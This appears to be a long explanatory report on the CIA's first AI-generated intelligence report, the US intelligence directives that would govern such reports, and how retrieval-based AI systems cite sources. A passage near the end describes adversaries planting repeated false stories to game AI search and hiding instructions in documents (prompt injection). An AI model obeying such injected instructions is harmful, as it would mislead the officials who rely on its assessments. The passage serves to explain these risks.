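# AI-written CIA intelligence reports: analytic standards and responsibility for errors

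## The announcement and how the CIA normally writes a report

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the main foreign intelligence service of the United States. Its officers gather information abroad, much of it from spies. Its analysts combine that with what other agencies collect and write assessments for the president, cabinet members, military commanders and other officials. The CIA belongs to the US intelligence community (IC), a group of government organisations that work under common rules from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Some of those rules cover how to describe a source, word a doubt and argue for a conclusion in writing. Two large failures in the early 2000s led to these writing rules, and their drafters had human analysts in mind.

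In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. Several news outlets called the report autonomous. The CIA has not published it, so outsiders cannot judge it directly. Officials who receive a report like it will have to decide how much to trust it and whom to hold responsible if it is wrong. Both decisions depend on what the CIA produced and on what normally happens to a report before officials receive it.

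### What Ellis announced

Ellis spoke on 9 April 2026 in Washington, at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence* puts attendance at more than 700. The CIA (2025) announced his swearing-in as deputy director on 10 February 2025 and listed earlier posts as general counsel of the National Security Agency and of the House intelligence committee.

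The coverage contains very little about the report itself. Below the headline, Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* mentions it in one sentence, stating that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises a Politico story, describes the 300 projects as tests in areas such as data processing and translation.

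Most of the remarks that journalists quoted were about the future. Ellis said that within the next couple of years all of the agency's analytic platforms will include "AI co-workers", a classified version of generative AI (AI that produces text or other content). Defense One quoted him as saying that these "won't do the thinking for our analysts". They will help draft key judgments (the main conclusions at the head of an analytic report), edit for clarity, and compare drafts with the standards that analysts have to meet. The tools would also sort incoming material and flag trends for people to look into. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and he expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". He said humans would still make the key decisions, but no press account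 has him explaining which decisions those are.

The CIA was already using AI before the announcement. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, described analysts using it to triage, translate and transcribe material. Fortune (2024) reported that, earlier still, a Silicon Valley contractor working on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking had found twice as many suspect companies as human-only analysis, and 400% more people. The CIA also runs a platform called OSIRIS, which condenses large volumes of open-source material into summaries and lets analysts question it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. AI was therefore already writing text for analysts to read, but in April 2026 Ellis added that the agency counted a piece of AI output as an intelligence report in its own right.

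### Whose word is "autonomous"?

None of the press accounts quotes Ellis's sentence about the report. They all paraphrase it, and the paraphrases disagree.

Defense One, which had a staff member at the event, wrote that the agency "used AI to generate" a report. Politico called it the agency's first autonomous intelligence report, without putting "autonomous" in quotation marks. The Decoder, drawing on Politico's article, called it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, opens by saying without qualification that the report came about "without human involvement", but says two paragraphs later that it "may be the first" of that kind. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary of the day by the event's host, SCSP, describes the report as "AI-assisted".

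The report has been described in two different ways, as AI-assisted and as produced without human involvement, and both descriptions come from the same few words in one speech. "Without human involvement" has the weakest support, because it is Semafor's wording and none of the published quotations from Ellis back it. Ellis did use the word "autonomous", but the only direct quotation that contains it is about a "mission partner" up to ten years away. He may have applied it to the report as well, or Politico's reporter may have chosen it. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a longer version of the Defense One story, adds that humans "would still be looped into the process", but that phrase is also the reporter's and refers to the work of the future co-workers.

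SCSP says that it put videos of the summit on its YouTube channel, but its event page has no transcript. Ellis's exact wording has to be checked against the recording, because the written accounts are not enough to establish it. Together, those accounts support only the claim that an AI system generated the text of something the CIA calls an intelligence report. How much people did before and after that is unknown.

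### What is not public

Quite a lot else is unknown too.

- The subject. Nobody has said what country or issue the report covered, or whether it drew on secret sources or only on open ones. A report built on news articles and public data would be a fairly small step from what OSIRIS already does.
- The classification.
- The model. Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and wants several suppliers, so the choice of maker is wide open. Earlier in 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out tools from one large developer, Anthropic.
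- The readers. The report may have gone to policymakers, or it may have been an experiment that stayed inside the agency.
- The review. No account tells whether anyone checked, edited or approved the text, or what instructions the system received.
- The date. Defense One places the report in 2025 in one sentence and calls it recent in another.

Later statements have not provided the missing details. Ratcliffe (2026), the agency's director, did not mention the report in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, a speech on technology at the CIA given on 30 June. He did say that "only people can decide which path to follow", but this is a general principle about choices and does not indicate who read the AI's draft.

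### Two documents with the same name

The most important missing fact is the kind of document it was, because people in the field use "intelligence report" for two quite different things.

*AI and Expertise*, which Martin wrote under a pen name for the CIA's own journal, splits intelligence work into sensing and sense-making. Sensing means recruiting a source with access to a foreign government's deliberations, photographing missile sites from space, or intercepting the messages of people planning an attack. A collection report passes on what a source said or a sensor recorded, with little or no interpretation. Sense-making turns many such reports into something a policymaker can use. The result is an analytic product, also called finished intelligence, which contains interpretation and judgments.

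Suppose a source in a foreign defence ministry tells a CIA officer that the minister wants a missile test in the spring. The collection report records the remark and how the source came to know it, without judging whether a test will happen. An analyst then reads the report alongside satellite photographs of an empty launch site and a file of the minister's earlier promises, most of them broken, and writes that a spring test is unlikely. This second document is an analytic product, and its judgment can be right or wrong whether or not the source told the truth.

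An AI system that turns an officer's notes into a collection report translates, summarizes and formats them. The main danger is that it garbles what the source said. An AI system that writes an analytic product has to weigh thin, conflicting evidence and reach a judgment. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another article in the CIA's journal, illustrates this with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." If an AI did that analysis unaided, the CIA delegated much more than paperwork.

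There is a little evidence on each side. Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a commentator's admiring account of the speech, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the agency that runs spies. That directorate is separate from the Directorate of Analysis, as Ewbank explained in an interview on SpyCast (2024), so the detail would point to a collection report. But Legaltech Monitor gives no quotation for it, and no other account repeats it. The article is also too careless to rely on for a single word, because its table lists a doubling of the CIA's reporting on foreign technology as a 200% increase, which would be a tripling.

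Politico's story, however, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, begins with the CIA's mission of analysing foreign countries' plans and capabilities and introduces AI in that context. Defense One also mentions the report alongside Ellis's plans for analysts' tools. On balance, this slightly favours reading the report as an analytic product. But the position of a sentence in a news story is weak evidence, and the two kinds of document fall under different rules.

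### How people write an analytic product

A short item for the next morning's briefing can go from question to reader in a day, while an estimate representing the views of the whole intelligence community usually takes weeks or months. Both go through much the same stages.

The first step is collection, in which case officers meet their sources, satellites take pictures, and other agencies intercept communications, roughly in line with priorities that policymakers have set. At the CIA, a collection management officer reviews a case officer's write-up, removes details that could expose the source, adds a description of the source's access and track record, and sends the report to people who need to see it.

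The analyst who covers the subject reads this traffic every day, along with diplomatic cables, the press and academic work. A paper may begin with an official's question, or the analyst may notice a change and propose one. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes the core of the job as detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between competing interpretations, assessing confidence, drawing out dissent and building consensus. The draft usually puts its conclusions first, then the evidence and reasoning, with references to the underlying reports.

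The next stage is coordination, in which the analyst sends the draft to colleagues who cover related subjects, partly to find out whether they agree. These colleagues work in other CIA offices and often in other agencies. A missile engineer may object to a sentence that a specialist in a country's politics thought harmless. The analyst then changes the wording, argues the point, or records the disagreement in the text. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, for example, included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which refused to join the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

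Managers also review the draft, starting with the analyst's immediate superior and moving up. They ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whether the paper answers the question, and whether it contradicts what the agency said recently and, if so, why. They may send it back several times. Editors work on the language, and someone confirms the classification. The finished paper states the agency's view, not just the analyst's.

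The report then goes to readers outside the office that produced it, a step called dissemination. The most sensitive items go into the President's Daily Brief, a classified digest for the president and a few senior officials. A briefer often sits with the reader and takes questions back. Other readers get reports over classified networks. In either case, a reader with doubts can, at least in principle, reach someone who knows why a particular sentence says "probably".

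### Where a language model comes in

Ellis did not name the system used for the report, but it was almost certainly a language model, an AI system that writes by predicting what comes next. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the passage is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that its predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. They can also connect it to tools so that it can search a database, read what it finds and write from that. Such a system can do much of an analyst's desk work.

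A language model produces a sentence in the same way whether or not a document supports it. Giving the model good source material makes a well-founded sentence much more likely, and further training helps, but an unsupported sentence can still be as fluent as a supported one. A confident, well-written paragraph is therefore even weaker evidence that a model has drawn on the file than that a human analyst has read it, though in the analyst's case it is at least weak evidence.

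Most of the tasks Ellis described for the future AI co-workers belong to the drafting stage: sorting material, proposing key judgments and editing. Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards would take over part of the managers' review. Nothing in the press accounts indicates that the AI would coordinate or release reports. "Autonomous" could therefore plausibly mean that the system went from source material to finished draft by itself, and that people coordinated and approved the draft as usual. It may also be that the report never went to a policymaker. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, told the same summit that analysts should be free to experiment broadly without exposing unrefined output to policymakers, according to SCSP's summary. He was not speaking for the agency or about this report, but an internal first trial would fit his advice. Semafor's headline suggests that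 the text went from the AI to the reader without any human involvement, which would mean that the CIA had dropped every stage after drafting. That is possible, but Ellis's statements on record don't imply it.

### Why there are common standards

The stages of review did not prevent the failures that led to today's rules. In early 2000 the CIA knew that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held a US visa, but it did not get him put on a watchlist until August 2001. Weeks later he was one of the 11 September hijackers. The commission that investigated the attacks found that agencies had held parts of the relevant information but had not put them together.

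The Iraq failure was more a failure of analysis. The October 2002 estimate told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The claim about mobile biological weapons plants rested largely on the false story of one defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question until 2004. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. Readers in 2002 would have had trouble seeing this because the estimate often did not show how little evidence supported its firm claims.

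Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The act created the post of DNI and required the DNI to assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper analytic tradecraft. Tradecraft means the methods and standards analysts use to source, reason about and word their judgments. The DNI's office (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, in 2007 to carry out this requirement, and the DNI approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023. Every year ODNI grades hundreds of finished products against the standards and reports to Congress.

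ICD 203 has five analytic standards. An analytic product must be:

1. objective;
2. independent of political considerations;
3. timely;
4. based on all available sources of intelligence;
5. in line with the nine tradecraft standards.

The tradecraft standards are the working part. They require analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind the product;
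2. express the uncertainty in major judgments and explain where it comes from;
3. keep the underlying information apart from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. consider alternative explanations or outcomes;
5. show why the matter is relevant to the reader and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether a judgment has changed from earlier products or stayed the same, and why;
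8. make accurate judgments;
9. use maps, charts and other visual material where they help.

Accuracy is the one item on the second list that a reader usually cannot check on the day the report arrives. A careful reader can at least begin to check most of the others from the text, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

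## Deciding which rules apply to the report

An official who wants to hold an AI-written report to a standard first has to show that the standard covers it. Three directives from the DNI matter most. ICD 203 sets the analytic standards and applies to a kind of document. ICD 206 governs how analytic products cite and describe their sources, and applies to a list of product lines. ICD 505 governs how intelligence agencies use AI, so it applies to the tool. None of them exempts a text because a machine wrote it, but each has gaps that could leave a machine-written report uncovered.

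### ICD 203 and the undefined "analytic product"

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires all of the intelligence community's analytic products, except purely law enforcement information, to be consistent with its five standards. Some of the wording fits a machine badly, such as the requirement that analysts work with awareness of "their own assumptions and reasoning". But most of the tradecraft standards describe the finished text, so a report can meet or fail them whether a person or an AI wrote it.

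How strictly the standards apply depends on the product. Agencies must apply them "in a manner appropriate to its purpose", its sources, its production timeline and its customers. A half-page item for tomorrow's briefing therefore does not have to discuss alternatives at the length of a national estimate. The CIA could defend a short AI-written report on the same grounds. The method of production is not among the four factors, so AI authorship would not excuse a sloppy report. A tight deadline is also a weaker excuse when a system can draft the report in minutes than when an analyst has only a few hours to write it.

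ICD 203 never defines "analytic product". The 2004 reform act behind it, in the passage that ODNI quotes on its website, refers to "finished intelligence products", which suggests that collection reports are not covered. Papers that never leave the agency are harder to classify. The general rule covers every analytic product, but the duty on agency heads covers only products "produced and disseminated by their element". A report written for an internal trial could therefore be an analytic product for which no agency head is responsible under that clause.

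### ICD 206 and the report nobody reviewed

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, applies more narrowly. Its citation rules bind only products on a central list, which ODNI compiles and updates every year. Each agency nominates types of product, or product lines, for the list in consultation with a deputy to the DNI. The directive does not name the listed products, so an outsider cannot tell from its text whether a new line of AI-written reports would be included.

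To be eligible for the list at all, a product has to be a "disseminated analytic product". The glossary in ICD 206 gives that term three conditions:

- the agency's analytic component created the product;
- the agency "reviewed or validated" it;
- the agency sent it to readers outside the agency.

The condition about who created the report could alone exclude some AI-written reports. If the CIA's technology staff built a system that wrote and sent assessments without involving the Directorate of Analysis, the CIA could argue that its analytic component had not created them.

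The review condition is more awkward. Suppose a system in the Directorate of Analysis writes an assessment and sends it to the White House before anyone at the CIA has read it. If no one validated it either, the assessment is not, read literally, a disseminated analytic product, and the sourcing rules do not apply to it. The agency would then have to show fewer sources for a report it had not checked than for one it had. The drafters can hardly have intended this. They were writing in January 2015 and probably added the condition to exclude loose drafts and informal messages.

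There are two reasonable replies to the literal reading. First, the CIA designates whole product lines, and every disseminated version of a product in a designated line must carry sourcing information. If an unreviewed report went out in such a line, the natural conclusion is that the CIA broke its own procedure, not that skipping the review exempted the report. Second, ICD 203 has no review condition and directs analysts to describe the quality of their sources in accordance with ICD 206. Even on the literal reading, then, the report might not need numbered endnotes, but it would still have to describe how good its sources were.

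Software could arguably do the validating. The word "or" means that validation is enough without review, and the glossary defines neither term. The text requires validation by the agency but doesn't mention a person. If a program compared every claim in a draft with the document cited for it, most people would call that validation.

However, engineers usually validate an AI system by testing it as a whole. A test might find that 97 of every 100 reports are sound without identifying the three bad ones, but the glossary requires the agency to have validated the product. ICD 505 also suggests that people should review a report before it goes out, because staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate, and they cannot do that after its release.

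The most defensible position is probably that an automated check can count if CIA officials have adopted it as the agency's own validation step, know what it tests and run it on each report. The case is much weaker for a model that grades its own draft when no official has decided that the grade is good enough. None of the directives settles the matter. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, also thinks the present rules need work, and in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, proposes policy changes so that more of the craft of intelligence can move into software.

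An agency that cannot comply has two options. It can ask ODNI in writing to exempt a product type if mission-critical circumstances will consistently prevent compliance. In a crisis, it can send a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. The second option was meant for urgent human work, and it should rarely be necessary for an AI system that retrieves its own documents.

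### ICD 505 and the waivers agencies grant themselves

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of ICD 505, covers AI that the intelligence community develops, acquires or uses, and AI that others use on its behalf. This includes the system that wrote the April report unless an exemption applies. One of the directive's three exemptions concerns agencies within a larger department, which the CIA is not, but the other two could apply.

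The exemption for free public tools covers a tool only if the public can use it without charge, the agency uses it on the same terms as everyone else, no intelligence agency has modified it, and the use is lawful. An analyst's use of a free chatbot to summarise a newspaper article is exempt. A model running on the CIA's classified network almost certainly is not, because the public cannot use it on the same terms. Exempt tools are still subject to the directive's section on risk management.

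The exemption for procurement tests covers trials that help an agency decide whether to buy or adopt a system, but only "so long as the capability is not otherwise used" in the agency's operations. If an analyst copies a paragraph from a trial into a real report, the CIA would have difficulty arguing that the trial was still just a test.

Where ICD 505 applies, agencies must, "when relevant", design and deploy AI so that their staff can adhere to the writing standards in ICD 203 and ICD 206. The AI's drafts need not meet those standards unaided. But a system that wrote persuasive assessments and kept no record of which document supported which sentence would fall short, because analysts could not cite the sources properly. The directive also holds staff accountable for analysis derived from AI and, with some exceptions, requires agencies to tell recipients about AI-produced material.

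If an AI system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification of all that data. A report based on newspapers could therefore be marked top secret because of other material the system had processed, and some of its intended readers would not be allowed to see it. Staff may apply a different marking if established classification guidance supports it. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, the federal body that oversees the classification system, issued a notice with separate guidance on the wider question of putting classified information into AI tools (ISOO, 2026).

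The weakest part of ICD 505 is its treatment of risk. It requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set up a risk management framework with minimum practices, but lets each agency waive those practices. The agency has to keep an inventory and report a waiver within three days to the chief AI officer, who passes it to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The directive does not require anyone outside the agency to approve the waiver, and it sets no criteria for waivers. By contrast, the CIA has to persuade ODNI to grant an exemption from the sourcing rules.

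How much this matters depends on how much risk the agency will accept. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said in June 2026 that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). His remarks suggest that he would not be reluctant to sign a waiver, though they do not show that the CIA has waived anything. A waiver can cover only the minimum risk practices, so the CIA cannot use one to exempt an analytic product from ICD 203 or itself from the duty to inform recipients.

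### What is in force in December 2026

The two writing directives have changed little since 2015. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, dates the current ICD 203 to 2 January 2015 and ICD 206 to 22 January 2015 in its list *Intelligence Community Directives*. Later amendments to ICD 203 dealt with annual training and the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints, and did not change the directive's scope. In December 2024, ICD 206 gained a companion standard on citing public, commercial and open-source information.

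ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203, 206 and 505 in a copy from July 2026. The list may be out of date, because ODNI has archived the site and stopped updating it. The policies are also under review for compliance with "Executive direction", according to a notice above the list. But no amendment or replacement has surfaced since, so it is reasonable to assume for now that all three directives remain in force.

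ICD 505 builds on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden issued in October 2024. An accompanying document, the AI Framework, restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing risk. ICD 505, signed three months later, made those restrictions and practices the minimum for the intelligence community's own risk framework.

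President Trump removed that floor on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not list that guidance, but the guidance presumably includes the AI Framework, since ICD 505 calls the framework NSM-25's companion document.

ICD 505 probably remained in force after NSM-25 ended, although someone could argue that it lapsed too, since one of its stated aims is to advance NSM-25's goals. Its legal authority comes from the National Security Act, a 2022 statute and Executive Order 12333, the standing order on intelligence activities, and it does not cite NSM-25 as an authority. NSPM-11 also orders the heads of intelligence agencies to update their policies once new guidance appears, which would make little sense if the existing policies had all lapsed in June.

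ICD 505 therefore remains in force but refers to documents that do not. A lawyer could argue that the directive adopted the 2024 practices as its own, so they bind agencies until the DNI changes it. Another could reply that practices taken from a rescinded memorandum no longer set a minimum. The argument that the practices still apply is considerably stronger if the chief AI officer had already written them into a separate framework. The same doubt applies to a clause in the directive's oversight section that directs agencies to assess the impact of their AI consistently with NSM-25 and the AI Framework. It does not affect the clauses on accountability, informing recipients and supporting the analytic standards, because they do not refer to either document.

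NSPM-11 gave the White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. No such policy appears to have been published by early December, so it may be late or it may have been issued without being made public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which sets out the committee's structure, suggests that the committee deals largely with cybersecurity, so its policy may have little to do with how reports are written. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so the CIA may already have new instructions that outsiders cannot read.

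The privacy group EPIC titled its 2026 response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*. "Removing guardrails" fairly describes what has happened to the risk practices until a replacement arrives. It describes the rules on analytic writing much less well, because NSPM-11 does not mention ICD 203 or ICD 206. The memorandum also requires testing and validation of AI systems and keeps agency heads accountable for legal and civil liberties obligations.

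In March 2026, ODNI, then led by Tulsi Gabbard, was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other technology tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The framework's subject is not closely related to analytic tradecraft, and there is no public sign of a finished version. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October. Clayton, who as DNI can amend all three directives, now also leads the administration's wider work on AI policy.

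A statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, also applies, and a president cannot rescind it by memorandum. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the statute as Congress amended it in December 2025. The DNI must maintain policies on how agencies acquire and use AI and must review them every year. As far as possible, those policies must cover publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, so it would be hard to interpret the exemption for free tools broadly. The intelligence community must also have testing standards proportionate to risk. A related provision requires each agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the AI the agency has bought or built. The law does not specify what an AI-written report must contain, so those requirements still come from ICD 203 and ICD 206.

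### One report in three versions

Take the missile test from the previous section, and suppose that the CIA gives a language model the job of writing it up.

In the first version, the work is an internal experiment. The model reads the whole file and concludes that a spring test is unlikely, and a few analysts compare its text with their own. ICD 206 does not apply, because no one outside the CIA receives the text. It is doubtful whether ICD 203 applies, because no definition settles the question. ICD 505 applies unless the CIA is only testing the model before buying it.

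In the second version, the model turns the officer's notes into a collection report, which the CIA sends to other agencies. The analytic standards do not bind this report because it is not finished intelligence, but collection has its own directives, such as ICD 304 on human intelligence. If the model adds a comment that the minister is probably bluffing, that comment is analysis, and it is sensible to hold it to ICD 203. ICD 505 applies in full, and its duty to inform recipients covers AI-produced data of any kind. The rules in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) also seem to apply, because they use the broader term "intelligence products".

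In the third version, the CIA sends the model's assessment to the White House. ICD 203 clearly applies. ICD 206 applies if the assessment belongs to a designated product line, but if nobody read it before the CIA sent it, the answer also depends on what "reviewed or validated" means, which is disputed.

| Rule | Internal experiment | Machine-written collection report | Assessment sent to policymakers |
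|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 (analytic standards) | Doubtful | No, except for any analytic comment | Yes, scaled to purpose and deadline |
| ICD 206 (sourcing) | No | No | Yes, if in a designated product line; open to dispute if nobody reviewed or validated it |
| ICD 505 (use of AI) | Yes, unless purely a procurement test | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum risk practices from NSM-25 and the AI Framework | Unclear since June 2026; the CIA could waive them | Unclear since June 2026; the CIA could waive them | Unclear since June 2026; the CIA could waive them |
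| Statutory duty to track AI performance | Yes, once the CIA has bought or built the system | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on revising and recalling products | Unlikely, as there are no outside recipients | Probably | Yes |
| Rules on classified information | Yes, if the file is classified | Yes | Yes, if the file is classified |

A text can also move from one column to another. Suppose a manager emails the experimental assessment to a contact at the Pentagon. The contact may take it for a finished product, even though it has been through none of the required steps. The contact would need to ask which office produced it, whether it belongs to a regular product line, and who approved its release.

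## Checking the report's sources

An AI-written assessment that falls under ICD 206 should have endnotes, which are the easiest place to start checking it. Anyone with access can check whether each cited document exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The sentence may still be false, because the document may be wrong. But a reader who finds several bad endnotes has good reason to stop checking and send the report back.

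### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's ICD 206 requires a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly, and each time a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. In the earlier missile test example, the judgment "A spring test is unlikely" needs endnotes even though no document contains that sentence, because it depends on the photographs of the empty launch site and the file of the minister's broken promises.

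An endnote has to give the source's producer, title, date, and a unique document identifier. It should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If a CIA cable records a minister's remark and an embassy summary repeats it, the endnote should cite the cable, since the summary may have left something out.

The most demanding element is the source descriptor, a short note on what affects a source's credibility. It can cover the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public information. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, they must use the descriptor in the source document, and they must indicate and explain any substantial change. For example, if a cable describes a source as an official with indirect access, an analyst can't call him "a well-placed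 official" without noting the change and giving a reason.

ODNI also strongly encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement. This statement covers the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and which sources corroborate or contradict each other. It may be the most useful paragraph in a report that AI wrote from hundreds of documents, because no reader will open every one.

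The directive warns against exhaustive source listings, so an AI system that lists every document it opened makes its report harder to check without making it more compliant. It also requires agencies to remove the sourcing from any product before they release it to the public, so outsiders could not check the April report's citations even if the CIA published it.

### Citing the AI itself

ICD 206 does not mention AI. Its companion standard of December 2024, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), partly addresses it. Federal News Network reports that this standard replaced a non-public 2017 document. Pangea Research, whose guide quotes the standard at length, says that the older version did not cover AI and that the new one requires analysts to cite AI tools in enough detail for a reader to evaluate what the tool contributed. Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, lists the details to record: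 the tool's name and version, its settings, its measured performance and the origin of its training data.

If an image-recognition program found no vehicles in the launch site photographs, a reader would want to know how often it misses vehicles and what confidence threshold it used for reporting one. Changing that threshold can change the number of vehicles it reports in the same photograph.

The standard's example for generative AI is less helpful. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the sample descriptor, which names a platform and quotes a prompt requesting a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Recording the prompt is useful, but a source descriptor should also convey how credible the source is, and the sample includes nothing about whether anyone checked that the National Geographic articles exist.

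The scope of ICS 206-01 is also unclear. Bob Wilkinson, who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that it applies to all-source analysis across the intelligence community. But its subject is public and commercial information, and a CIA model that writes from spies' reports fits that description poorly. Whether a model counts as a source also depends on what it does. An image-recognition program that counts vehicles is a source because it produces new information, but a language model that summarises a cable adds no evidence, and citing it in place of the cable would ignore the preference for the most original source. The sensible practice is to cite documents for the facts and describe the model separately.

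A piece in The Cipher Brief calls for sourcing standards to also cover the data that went into the AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. Those records would help an agency investigate a bad report, but they would be much less useful to a reader checking whether an endnote supports the sentence that cites it.

### How a language model finds and cites documents

A model cannot take in an intelligence service's whole archive at once, so engineers pair it with a search system, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a public version from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search researchers backed by the US standards agency NIST.

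1. Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them.
2. The system searches the index. The organisers' baseline combined two search methods, one centred on words and one on similarity of meaning, each of which returned 1,000 results.
3. Language models re-rank the results by relevance, and the system keeps the best 100.
4. A model reads passages from that list and writes the answer, attaching to each sentence the identifiers of the passages that are supposed to support it.

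*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a research agent to three actions: search, open a page, and stop. The agent repeats the first two until it has a pool of evidence, then writes from that evidence.

Larger systems divide the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual roles. A searcher condenses the documents it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. The model that writes the final sentence may therefore never have received the original document.

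In the simplest designs, the model generates citations the same way it generates any other text, writing "[12]" because that is a likely continuation. Engineers can rule out invented sources by restricting the model to identifiers of documents that the system actually retrieved, but the model can still cite the wrong one.

### Where the process goes wrong

The simplest failure is a citation that does not support its sentence. Hirsch and colleagues found that the orchestrator in TrajectoryKit, an open-source report-writing system, repeatedly attached invented but precise statistics to real sources that did not contain them. They also traced cases in which a searcher made up a claim and the later models repeated it accurately, along with its citation. Because the final sentence matched the model's notes, a reviewer could find the error only by checking the original document.

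A lost caveat is harder to spot. Suppose the cable about the missile test opens with a caveat that the source heard the minister's remark from a subordinate, and records the remark two paragraphs later. If the software splits the cable between these passages, the system may retrieve the remark without the caveat. The report then states that the minister wants a spring test and cites the correct cable, so a checker who looks only for the remark will find it. The checker also has to compare the report's source descriptor with the one in the cable.

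People also omit caveats. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that one of its sources on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons plants was a fabricator, but the October estimate still included his claims.

Several reports can also come from one source. Curveball, the defector behind the mobile weapons claim, was the source of almost 100 separate US intelligence reports. A model that counts each report as an independent source would find overwhelming agreement among them. For open sources, ICS 206-01 addresses part of the problem. Pangea Research explains that when a provider did not create the data, the citation should name who did and describe any later changes. Secret sources are harder to trace because agencies hide their identities. Two reports may describe the same person in different words, and perhaps only the officers who run the source know it.

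In the last kind of failure, an adversary deliberately misleads the AI. The adversary can publish the same false story on fifty sites, worded to match the AI's likely web searches. The search step ranks passages by relevance and does not check whether they are true, so the planted story may rank first and appear to have fifty confirmations. An adversary can also hide instructions in a document, such as an order to disregard earlier reporting. This attack is called prompt injection, and the model may obey because it receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text. A citation check gives little protection against planted material, because a forged document can fully support the sentence that cites it.

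### How often citations fail

Researchers measured much of this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on systems that search the open web. Their results vary greatly, partly because they counted different things.

The most basic test is whether the cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten commercial models and agents. Between 3% and 13% probably never existed, since they led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy of them. The rate was highest for a research agent from Google, which also cited the most pages per question.

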